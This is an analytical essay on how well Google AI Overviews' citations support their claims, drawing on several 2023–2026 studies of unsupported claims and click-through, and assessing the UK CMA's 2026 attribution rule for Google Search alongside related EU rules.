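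Two weeks later, Clark found a version with the source icons at the bottom of the overview instead of the top. Hovering over them displayed the full list of citations, as Schwartz reported in *Google Placing Citation/Source Icons At Bottom Of AI Overviews* (2026). These sightings may be of experiments, and don't show what most users see.

### How the researchers judged a claim

The 11% figure for unsupported claims comes from *Measuring Google AI Overviews*. Between 13 March and 21 April 2026, the researchers ran 55,393 trending searches in a fresh browser in Virginia. Only 13.7% of the searches produced an overview, partly because few were questions. Among questions, the share was 64.7%. The 7,583 overviews collected typically had eight links each.

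They then used a language model, Grok 4.1 Fast, to split the overviews into claims that each stated one fact and made sense alone. This gave 98,020 claims that they could check. The model compared each claim with the text of all the pages that the overview cited, and chose one of five labels:

| Label | What it means | Share of claims |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | A cited page directly states the claim | 84.6% |
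| Vague | A cited page supports it in broader terms | 4.4% |
| Ambiguous | The cited pages disagree about it | 1.4% |
| Incorrect | A cited page contradicts it | 2.7% |
| Omitted | No cited page mentions it | 7.0% |

The last three rows make up the 11.0%. One overview described Artemis II as orbiting the Moon, although a cited page said it would loop around the Moon without entering orbit. The researchers labelled this claim incorrect. Another overview said Coachella tickets were available on AXS, which none of its cited pages mentioned, so that claim counted as an omission.

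This method is fairly generous to Google because it counts a claim as supported if any page cited in the overview supports it, even if the link beside the claim leads elsewhere. Two people reviewed 100 of the model's labels and agreed with 98. But only 20 of the 100 were "clear" labels, and one of those was too generous. Claims labeled clear make up 85% of the total, so if even a few percent of them had no support, the unsupported share would rise by several points.

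The average overview contained about 13 claims, so even a low rate of unsupported claims affects many overviews. Only 41.9% of overviews had support for every claim. Most of the others had one or two unsupported claims, but in 2.7% of all overviews, fewer than half of the claims had support.

### Why omission was the commonest failure

Omitted claims outnumbered incorrect ones by 2.6 to 1, partly because a claim counts as incorrect only if a cited page discusses the same fact and contradicts it. Any extra detail from the model's training or from a page it doesn't cite counts as an omission. The study can't show where these details came from.

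Some of the omissions come from the study's method. The researchers did not read pages on sites such as Facebook, YouTube and Reddit, which supplied about 14% of the links. About 60% of the claims labelled omitted or incorrect were in overviews that cited at least one such page. If the unread pages supported all of these claims, the unsupported share would fall from 11.0% to 5.3%.

The researchers treat 5.3% as a minimum, but that figure doesn't account for live information. For weather searches, Google takes current figures from a data feed, and the cited forecast page may have changed before the researchers saved it. Only 48% of claims in the climate category, which weather searches dominate, counted as supported. With 128 overviews of about 13 claims each, that category could account for up to 0.9 percentage points of the unsupported share. The true figure for the searches studied is probably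 between 4% and 11%, unless the model marked many unsupported claims as supported.

A claim that is missing from the cited pages isn't necessarily false, and AXS may well have sold Coachella tickets. But confirming that a claim is missing is tedious because the reader has to read every cited page, while a single passage is enough to confirm a contradiction.

### Sources from beyond the first page

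On average, 29.8% of the domains cited in an overview did not appear on the first page of results for the same search. Only 25% were among the top five results. Google describes overviews as backed by "top web results", which suggests more overlap. A likely explanation is query fan-out, in which Google also runs related searches. A page that ranks well for a related search may not rank well for the user's own words. The researchers did not test this explanation.

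On a credibility scale from 0 to 1, these additional sources scored slightly higher on average than the cited pages that also appeared in the results (0.76 compared with 0.72).

Readers who want to know where a particular claim in an overview came from therefore need the overview's own links, since they often can't find out from the results below it. Those results can still be useful as a partly independent check.

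Those links also change quickly. When the same search produced overviews on different days, the researchers compared each one with the next. The average ratio of shared links to all distinct links in the two overviews was 0.16. A reader who returns the next day to check an answer may find a different set of sources. Links for trending topics probably change faster than most, but *User First Intelligence* (2026), a paper on measuring search and AI answers, cites an audit by Grossman and colleagues that found similarly low overlap between products. Across 11,500 queries, Google Search, AI Overviews and Gemini averaged less than 0.2 on the same measure.

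### Why a reputable source didn't help

Pages cited in overviews had an average credibility score of 0.73, compared with 0.61 for the first page of results. Aral and colleagues found the opposite in searches from 2024 and 2025, using a rating that sorts sites into broad classes.

The overviews' advantage in the newer study seems to come largely from citing less social media and video. User-generated content made up 14% of the overviews' links and 41% of the first-page links. When the researchers included only sites that another credibility rating also covered, the gap on their original scale shrank from 0.12 to less than 0.01. For health questions, Agnoli and colleagues found that pages cited in overviews scored lower than the top five results on four of six credibility criteria. The overviews cited more commercial publishers, such as WebMD, and fewer academic and government sources.

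*Measuring Google AI Overviews* found that the quality of the cited sources was largely independent of how well they supported the overviews' claims. This makes sense because the credibility score describes a website's general reputation, while support depends on whether the model reported a particular page accurately. A model can add an unsupported detail when summarizing a good article as easily as when summarizing a bad one. In the Artemis example, the cited page had the right information, but the overview got it wrong.

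Citing better sources therefore wouldn't solve the problem on its own, because a reader who recognises a trusted publisher but doesn't open the source hasn't checked whether it supports the claim.

Agnoli and colleagues also graded the overviews for accuracy, using criteria that doctors had written for each question. They found no relation between an overview's accuracy and how well its cited pages supported it.

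### Why other tests found more unsupported claims

Two other tests of AI Overviews in 2026 found much less support. In the health study, cited pages supported an estimated 56.7% of the statements that had citations, and 20.8% of all statements were factual claims with no citation. When a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head, the overview included an instruction to keep the child awake that was not in any of the cited pages.

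Oumi, an AI startup, ran the other test with the New York Times, using a benchmark of factual questions called SimpleQA. Search Engine Land reports that overviews answered 91% correctly in February, up from 85% the previous October. But Oumi itself reports that cited sources supported only 67% of the claims.

| Test | Questions | What the researchers compared | Supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Measuring Google AI Overviews* | Trending searches | Single facts with all the cited pages | 89.0% |
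| Oumi | SimpleQA questions | Claims with cited sources | 67% |
| Agnoli and colleagues | Detailed health questions | Cited statements with their own citations | 56.7% |

Differences in the questions explain some of this range. The health questions averaged 44 words, and many needed advice that depended on the person's circumstances. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, 94.8% of health claims had support, but the health claims came from only 74 overviews on trending topics.

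The same answers can also score much better or worse depending on whether researchers check them fact by fact or sentence by sentence. Suppose 89% of single facts have support and errors fall at random. A sentence with two facts would then have full support 79% of the time, and a sentence with three facts 70% of the time.

Oumi's figures also show why an unsupported claim shouldn't be counted as wrong. Unsupported claims in correct overviews made up 29% of all claims, and those in incorrect overviews made up 4%, so nearly nine in ten unsupported claims were in overviews that answered the question correctly.

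### Two earlier tests of AI search

The method of checking answers against their citations goes back to the first commercial systems. In early 2023, Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, had 34 people judge answers from Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat to 1,450 queries. They used two measures:

- *Citation recall* is the share of sentences about the world that their citations fully support. A sentence without a citation counts as unsupported. The average was 51.5%.
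- *Citation precision* is the share of citations that support the sentence they belong to. The average was 74.5%.

Systems whose answers seemed more helpful tended to have less accurate citations. Liu and colleagues suggest that some systems copied closely from web pages, which made their citations accurate but their answers less relevant. The study compared only four systems, so this pattern could easily be a coincidence.

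In March 2025, Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* reported a test of eight AI search tools by the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University. The researchers gave each tool excerpts from 200 news articles by 20 publishers and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. They chose only excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original among the first three results.

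The tools were wrong more than 60% of the time and rarely indicated uncertainty, according to Fortune (2025). Error rates ranged from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3 (eWeek, *Musk's Grok 3 '94% Inaccurate'*, 2025). More than half of the citations from Gemini and Grok 3 led to invented or broken URLs, according to TechStory.

The Tow Center's test measured whether a tool could identify a known article, not whether its citations supported an answer. Some of the publishers had also blocked the tools from their sites, so the correct response was often that the article couldn't be found. The 51.5% from 2023, the Tow Center's result and the 89.0% from 2026 therefore don't show steady progress. AI search has probably improved a lot since 2023, but these figures can't show by how much.

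### Whether people open the sources

The best-known evidence on clicks is Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025), which analysed 68,879 Google searches made by 900 American adults in March 2025. People clicked an ordinary result on 8% of visits to pages with an AI summary, compared with 15% of visits to pages without one. When there was a summary, they clicked a link in it on 1% of visits.

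Pew probably missed some clicks on sources because it recorded no more than three links from each summary. It also reran the searches in April to see which produced a summary, and some results would have changed by then. Searches with summaries were more often questions, which people might settle without visiting a website anyway. The comparison therefore doesn't establish that the summaries caused the drop in clicks.

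An experiment in early 2026 gives much stronger evidence of cause. Agarwal and Sen (2026) recruited 1,065 Americans to use a browser extension for two weeks in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*. For a randomly chosen group, the extension removed AI Overviews and moved the other results up to fill the space. More than 95% of the people in this group and the ordinary Google group noticed no change or weren't sure.

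| Searches that triggered an overview | Overview shown | Overview hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks to outside websites per search, excluding adverts | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Searches with no such click | 72% | 54% |

The overviews reduced clicks by about 38%. The effect came almost entirely from overviews at the top of the page. On searches that didn't trigger an overview, the groups with and without overviews behaved alike, as expected if the overviews caused the drop in clicks. Both groups were equally satisfied with their searches and rated the information about equally good.

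Agarwal and Sen counted clicks to outside websites from anywhere on the page, including an overview's sources. Their figure shows that clicks on those sources didn't make up for the visits that ordinary results lost, but it doesn't show how many people opened the sources.

People in this experiment also clicked far more often than those in Pew's data, even when overviews were shown. Pew looked only at the next page a person visited, and its participants were different, so the exact click rate depends a lot on the method. Both studies found fewer visits to websites when an AI summary was present.

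### What people say they do

For the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and News Report 2025*, Simon, Nielsen and Fletcher (2025) surveyed about 2,000 people in each of Argentina, Denmark, France, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States in June and July 2025. Of those who had seen AI search answers, about a third said they always or often clicked through to the sources, and 28% said they rarely or never did. Half said they trusted the answers, according to the institute's summary of the report.

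These claims are hard to reconcile with Pew's browsing data. Even if people who said they click "always or often" did so only half of the time, and nobody else ever clicked, users would open a source for about 17% of answers, assuming everyone sees the same number of answers. Pew's figure was 1%. The survey covered more countries and wasn't limited to Google, and Pew missed some clicks, but these differences are unlikely to explain such a large gap. People probably more readily remember the times they checked a source than the many times they didn't.

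According to the trade site PPC Land, the survey also found that 46% of people who trusted AI answers said they clicked through, compared with 20% of those who distrusted them. The site suggests that people use the links to find more information, not to check the answer. This is plausible, but people who distrust AI answers may also skip them and go straight to the ordinary results. That would fit the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, in which people with less trust in chatbots visited more outside pages but almost never used the chatbot's own links.

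If the people who use source links are mainly those who already trust the overview, the links help suspicious people least. Someone who opens a page for more detail may still notice that it contradicts the overview, but is less likely to notice that one of the overview's claims is missing from the page.

### When almost nobody opens the link

By a rough calculation, checking links protects very few readers. If 1,000 people each saw an overview like those in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, about 580 would see at least one unsupported claim. At Pew's click rate, about 6 of those 580 would open a link in the overview, and it might not be the one needed to check the unsupported claim.

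For nearly everyone else, a citation works mainly as a sign that the answer is reliable. Li and Aral found, using text from AI Overviews, that citations can slightly raise trust even though people don't react to bad links. This makes the accuracy of citations more important. Many readers would discover a bad citation if they opened it, but those who don't are reassured without checking the evidence.

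Google is much better placed than its users to check the citations. It could have a model compare each claim with the cited pages before showing the overview, much as the researchers did afterwards, and remove or mark any unsupported claim. This would take extra computing and might delay the answer. It would make the citations more trustworthy but not necessarily make the answers more accurate, because a cited page can be wrong.

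Few people open the links in source cards, but hiding the cards could still do harm, even if it removed some false reassurance. The people who open links include those with the most reason to doubt an answer. Publishers also need the visits, since at least half of the cited pages carry display advertising. The researchers who measured unsupported claims could do so only because Google showed which pages its overviews cited.

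## The United Kingdom's attribution rule for Google Search

Most of the Publisher Conduct Requirement took effect in the United Kingdom on 3 December 2026, six months after the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the UK's competition regulator, imposed it on Google. Google must now take reasonable steps to credit web pages clearly and accurately in its AI answers, give people a clear way to reach those pages, and explain publicly how it does this.

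The rule should protect the links, but it sets no minimum for how many claims the linked pages must support. The CMA may judge the rule's success partly by the number of links and users' reported trust, both of which could rise without users catching more mistakes.

### Why the CMA can make rules for one company

The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 lets the CMA designate a powerful company as having *strategic market status* in a digital activity. The CMA can then impose *conduct requirements*, which are rules for that company alone. It designated Google in general search on 10 October 2025, consulted on a draft publisher rule in January 2026 and imposed the final version on 3 June.

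A conduct requirement must be proportionate and serve at least one of the Act's three objectives. This one serves two, fair dealing and "trust and transparency". The CMA's *Notice under section 19(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act*, which contains the legal text, treats the attribution duty as a way of giving publishers accurate information about search. The duty is also meant to benefit users, but the CMA started from publishers' concerns that they had too little choice over Google's use of their content, that they knew too little about that use, and that Google attributed their content poorly.

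Besides requiring attribution, the rule says Google must let publishers withhold their content from training and from *grounding* (giving a model web pages to base an answer on). Google must also provide data on how users engage with publishers' content in AI answers, and must not rank publishers lower for opting out.

Under the rule, a publisher is anyone in any country who puts content on the web, but the rule covers only answers shown to people in the UK. The attribution duty applies to AI Overviews and AI Mode, Google's conversational version of search, but not to Google's Gemini assistant or competitors such as Perplexity. The rule runs until 10 October 2030 unless the CMA changes or revokes it.

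### What Google has to do

Paragraph 8 of the notice requires Google to attribute pages clearly and accurately and give users a clear way to reach them. Google must also publish an explanation of how it does this and of the steps it takes to "ensure and measure the factuality" of its AI answers. It may weigh attribution against "broader end-user experience, design aesthetics and source diversity".

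"Reasonable steps" refers to Google's efforts, so an AI Overview that credits a newspaper with a figure the paper never printed doesn't by itself put Google in breach. This is sensible, because nobody can guarantee every citation in a system that constantly writes new answers. But the rule sets no target, so people could disagree about whether Google's steps were reasonable when 11% of claims lacked support in a large American test this spring.

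The CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026) explains that attribution should let users test whether content is true and let publishers sustain the value of their brands. A good link often does both. But suppose a local newspaper uncovers long waiting times at a hospital and a national site repeats the story. If Google uses the local report and links to the national one, readers can still check the waiting times, but the local paper gets no visit or credit. In Wallat and colleagues' terms, users need a correct citation, but publishers also need it to be faithful, which means it must link to the source Google used.

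A newspaper's name and logo beside an answer keep its brand visible, but they don't help a reader find a particular sentence in a long article. The rule requires a clear way to reach the content, and a link to the top of the page would probably satisfy it.

### The dispute over attribution

The January draft required "sufficient" attribution. Many respondents, including the BBC, the Financial Times and the owners of the Guardian and the Daily Mail, asked the CMA to explain what "sufficient" meant, to require "prominent" attribution, or to set a minimum standard.

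Google opposed any attribution requirement. It argued that it already had an incentive to attribute content, and that the new opt-out would strengthen this incentive because unhappy publishers could leave. It also objected to the draft guidance's reference to content that made a "significant contribution" to an answer. Google said it was inherently hard to determine which content did so, and that the guidance might force it to show dozens of potentially irrelevant or unreliable sources. It thought this would make search worse, damage users' trust, harm publishers' reputations and perhaps reduce clicks.

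Google has a reason to show sources but a weaker reason to make them accurate, because people in Li and Aral's experiment didn't react to bad links.

Publishers also have little leverage in threatening to opt out. According to InternetUA's *Британія першою надала видавцям право вийти з ШІ-пошуку Google* (2026), a site that opts out gets no traffic from AI Overviews, AI Mode or the AI summaries in Google's Discover feed. Opting out removes the publisher's own links, but Google can still show an overview based on other sites' pages, which can still draw clicks away from outside websites, as overviews did in Agarwal and Sen's experiment.

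The CMA kept the requirement but changed its content:

| Issue | January draft | Final rule |
|---|---|---|
| Standard of attribution | "Sufficient" | Reasonable steps towards clear, accurate attribution and a clear means of access |
| Which sources count | Guidance referred to a "significant contribution" | No such test |
| Factuality | Guidance referred to metrics | Google explains how it ensures and measures factuality |

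It also decided against a dedicated complaints process and left the design of citations to Google.

### Which pages deserve a link

The CMA dropped "significant contribution" because the term was ambiguous and because it is technically hard to identify the pages that meet it. This reasoning is fair, since a model may combine a fact that appears on five pages with something it learned in training, and researchers still struggle to tell which page it relied on. Publishers would gain little from a test that is so hard to apply.

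Google's warning about unreliable sources is less convincing. If an unreliable page contributed significantly to an answer, readers have more reason to know about it. Leaving it off the list would make the answer look better without improving it. The warning makes more sense if Google meant that a crude measure of contribution would pick out pages that had hardly affected the answer.

The CMA could instead have required a link to a supporting page for every factual claim taken from the web. Nobody would have to look inside the model to apply this requirement, and outside researchers have already measured something close to it. It wouldn't require dozens of links, because the average overview in the American test contained only about 13 claims and one page can support several. The requirement would serve readers well, but it would only partly protect the local newspaper in the hospital example,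 because a link to any page with the same figure would satisfy it.

The rule's final text does not make clear whether Google must credit a page that shaped an answer when another page supports the same claim. This ambiguity will probably matter most to publishers of original reporting, since other sites are likely to repeat what they report.

### Accuracy figures

The CMA gave several reasons for not making Google publish factuality metrics. AI answers vary and can't always be accurate, and the metrics might be commercially sensitive. Publishing them could also put Google at a disadvantage, because people couldn't compare its error rate with those of competitors that published nothing. The CMA had also seen no evidence that Google was less factual than comparable services.

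The problem of comparison is real, because a company that discloses a 9% error rate may look worse than one that is wrong 15% of the time and doesn't disclose it. The lack of evidence is a weaker argument, because people can't easily show that a service is less accurate than others when none of the companies publish figures.

In a post about AI Overviews, Google (2024) also said its tests found their accuracy on par with that of featured snippets, the short extracts it shows from web pages, but 9to5Google noted that it shared no data to support this. The Deep View's *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* (2026) reports that when Oumi's test found many unsupported claims, a Google spokesperson objected that it used one AI to grade another on an old benchmark full of errors, and that the questions didn't reflect real searches. Some of these objections are reasonable, but Google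 is the company best placed to run a better test on real searches and publish the result.

The CMA could have answered the objections about secrets and competitors by asking Google for its factuality figures in confidence. Google must already send the CMA a confidential compliance report with detailed metrics. But when the CMA describes what the report will cover on attribution, it mentions only a description of Google's approach and of the information Google has published. Google therefore has to explain how it measures factuality but doesn't have to disclose the results.

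A factuality figure would have been an imperfect measure of attribution because accuracy was unrelated to support from the cited pages in the health study by Agnoli and colleagues. Publishers would learn more from the share of citations that misrepresent the cited page, ideally with separate figures for large sites.

### Complaints

A few consultation respondents wanted a process for publishers to get misattributions corrected. The CMA thought this would be too onerous because Google's index covers several billion websites and a significant fraction of them might complain. It pointed instead to the existing thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and to publishers' ability to withdraw the affected pages.

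Neither the buttons nor withdrawing a page is a good substitute. The CMA acknowledges that publishers can't see the data Google collects from the buttons. A publisher that withdraws a page loses its links because of Google's mistake, and the false claim may remain with a different citation. Google told the CMA that page-level opt-outs wouldn't solve systemic factuality problems, because its answers vary from one occasion to the next. Google doesn't have to provide these opt-outs until 3 March 2027.

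That variation is also an argument against a complaints process, because Overviews for the same search share few links from one day to the next, and a mistake may have disappeared before anyone reviews it. A narrower process could accept only recurring errors documented with dated screenshots, which would exclude most trivial complaints.

The CMA has a separate rule on fair ranking, which also covers AI Overviews (Southern, 2026, *Google Must Give Notice Before Significant Ranking Changes*). Google's new ranking documentation includes an appeal route for the UK (Southern, 2026, *Google Documents Advance Notice For Significant Ranking Updates*). This route exists even though ranking disputes also involve a huge number of sites, so the size of the index doesn't seem to rule out every kind of individual review.

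### Prominence and design

The CMA declined to prescribe a design because people can reasonably disagree about the best one, and a fixed format could make search worse or hold back new ideas. The experiments support some caution, since neither the format of explanations nor the number of citations clearly affected people's ratings. If the CMA had fixed the number or position of links in June, it might well have chosen badly.

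The CMA could have set a minimum result for Google to achieve and let Google choose the design. For example, it could have required that most people in a test be able to find the passage behind a given claim within 30 seconds. Google could have met this requirement with hover cards, quotations or something new. Publishers would still have had their minimum standard, and it would have been closer to what users need than a rule about font size.

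Without one, much depends on how "clearly" is interpreted. The overviews seen this autumn with no source card, or with source icons at the bottom, may only have been tests or bugs. If Google adopted such a design in the UK, the CMA would have to decide whether the sources were still clear enough, and Google could cite design aesthetics in its defence.

### What Google has published

Google released several documents on 24 November, nine days before the deadline. Schwartz's *Google Search Ranking Hub, New Ranking Principles, Feedback & AI Training Control Documents* (2026) lists an explainer on the difference between training and grounding and another on attribution. The attribution explainer, *Attribution and Factuality in Search Generative AI Features*, covers how Google chooses links, how it checks that answers and links are accurate, and what publishers can do about misattribution.

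Schwartz (2026), in *Google Explains How Links Are Selected & Shown In AI Overviews & AI Mode*, quotes its account of how pages reach an answer:

1. For an AI Overview on a web search, Google checks that the ranked results are relevant and gives the model snippets from them.
2. The model may also run related searches (query fan-out).
3. The model writes the answer from these results, then cites and links to pages that support it.
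4. Google decides which supporting links to show and how, balancing relevance and quality against a clear layout and a diverse set of sources.

This account is more informative than the older guidance, which left it unclear whether a linked page had informed the text. The third step suggests that Google chooses citations after the model has used the search results, picking pages that support the text. That helps readers who want to check a claim, but it doesn't guarantee a link to the page that supplied it. Under the fourth step, even a supporting page can be left without a link. A publisher that finds its reporting in an answer without a link can't tell from this account whether Google preferred another source or had no room.

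The page describes links as appearing where they are "most helpful to people as they explore a topic". The CMA wants people to be able to check the answer, which can require a different link. Someone reading about hospital waiting times might find a broad article on the health service useful, but to check a figure in the answer they need the page that contains it.

Google has also been working on the data it must give publishers. Schwartz (2026) reports in *Google Search Consolidated Its AI Documentation* that Google updated its guidance by 2 December to cover new data on clicks and click-through rates in Search Console, its tool for website owners. The Daily Mail and Trusted Reviews were among the publishers waiting for click data before trying the opt-out, according to Abu-Fadel (2026) in *Publishers wait for click data before testing Google’s AI opt-out*.

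These figures could show whether attribution brings readers to the source, but the CMA let Google combine the figures for AI Overviews and AI Mode. Suppose a site gets 600 clicks a month from overviews and 400 from AI Mode. Google then makes the links in overviews less visible while AI Mode grows, and the numbers become 450 and 550. The publisher still sees 1,000 clicks and can't tell that its links in overviews are getting fewer of them. Google argued that people increasingly move between the two features, so separate figures would be volatile and misleading. That may be true for small sites, but a large publisher probably gets enough clicks for separate figures to be useful.

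As of 5 December, the duty had been in force for two days, so these documents were most of the evidence about compliance. Google appears to have published something on each subject in the second half of paragraph 8. Judging whether its steps to attribute content are reasonable in practice would require a sample of answers shown to people in the UK.

### How the CMA will check

Google must report to the CMA every six months during the first year, and then annually if the CMA is generally satisfied. The CMA expects Google to publish a summary. Publishers asked for an independent audit at the start, but the CMA decided against one. It can still commission an expert report or open an investigation if it becomes concerned.

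The CMA says it may assess whether the attribution duty is effective using data on how many links AI answers contain and how often they appear, or qualitative evidence of users' trust. Both are poor measures of whether people can check an answer. Google could double the number of links by adding pages on roughly the same subject without making any claim easier to check. Trust can also rise without good reason, as the experiments with broken and irrelevant citations suggest.

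It is hard to measure how often Google's AI Overviews link to sources. *Google AI Overviews Showing More External Links* (Schwartz, 2026) describes data in which the share of overviews with external links jumped from almost none to over 25%. In the same month, Agnoli and colleagues found citations in about 91% of overviews for health questions. The two sets of searches probably differed, and the first count may also have covered only one kind of link.

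The CMA would learn more by checking whether each link in a random sample of UK answers supports the claim beside it. It could also give people answers with known errors and measure how many of the errors they catch using the links. Neither test would require Google to use a particular page design.

### What the rule leaves out

The rule doesn't require Google to show how confident it is in an answer, or to warn that an answer is one-sided or relies on an old page. These omissions follow from the CMA's focus on publishers, who gain little from a confidence score. They may also be wise for now, since an uncertainty bar didn't improve people's decisions in the medical experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues, and a legal duty to show a badly calibrated score could do harm.

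The lack of limitation notices is harder to defend, because attribution alone deals poorly with the most common failure in AI Overviews, a claim that none of the cited pages mention. The duty concerns publishers' content, so it doesn't cover a detail that the model made up, which has no publisher to credit. If Google marked such claims, readers would know which parts of the answer they can't check through its links. The checking needed to find those claims would also help Google meet its duty to attribute accurately.

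### The European Union's rules

The EU's AI Act requires a different kind of disclosure. Under Article 50, providers must tell people that they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious, and must mark generated text so that software can detect it. The original Act applied both duties from 2 August 2026, but the marking duty may have started later for existing products, because the European Commission proposed in 2025 to give them longer. Providers of general-purpose models must also publish a summary of their training content, a duty that has applied to new models since August 2025. None of these duties requires a search answer to name its sources, state its confidence or describe its limitations.

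The EU's Digital Markets Act, which governs how the largest platforms treat other businesses, is closer to the UK regime. But this year's decision against Google Search under that law did not cover AI Overviews, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Google faces cease-and-desist orders on nine services in EU search decision*. The Commission is separately investigating whether Google's use of online content for AI breaks competition law. The CMA says it will consider developments elsewhere when it reviews its own rule.
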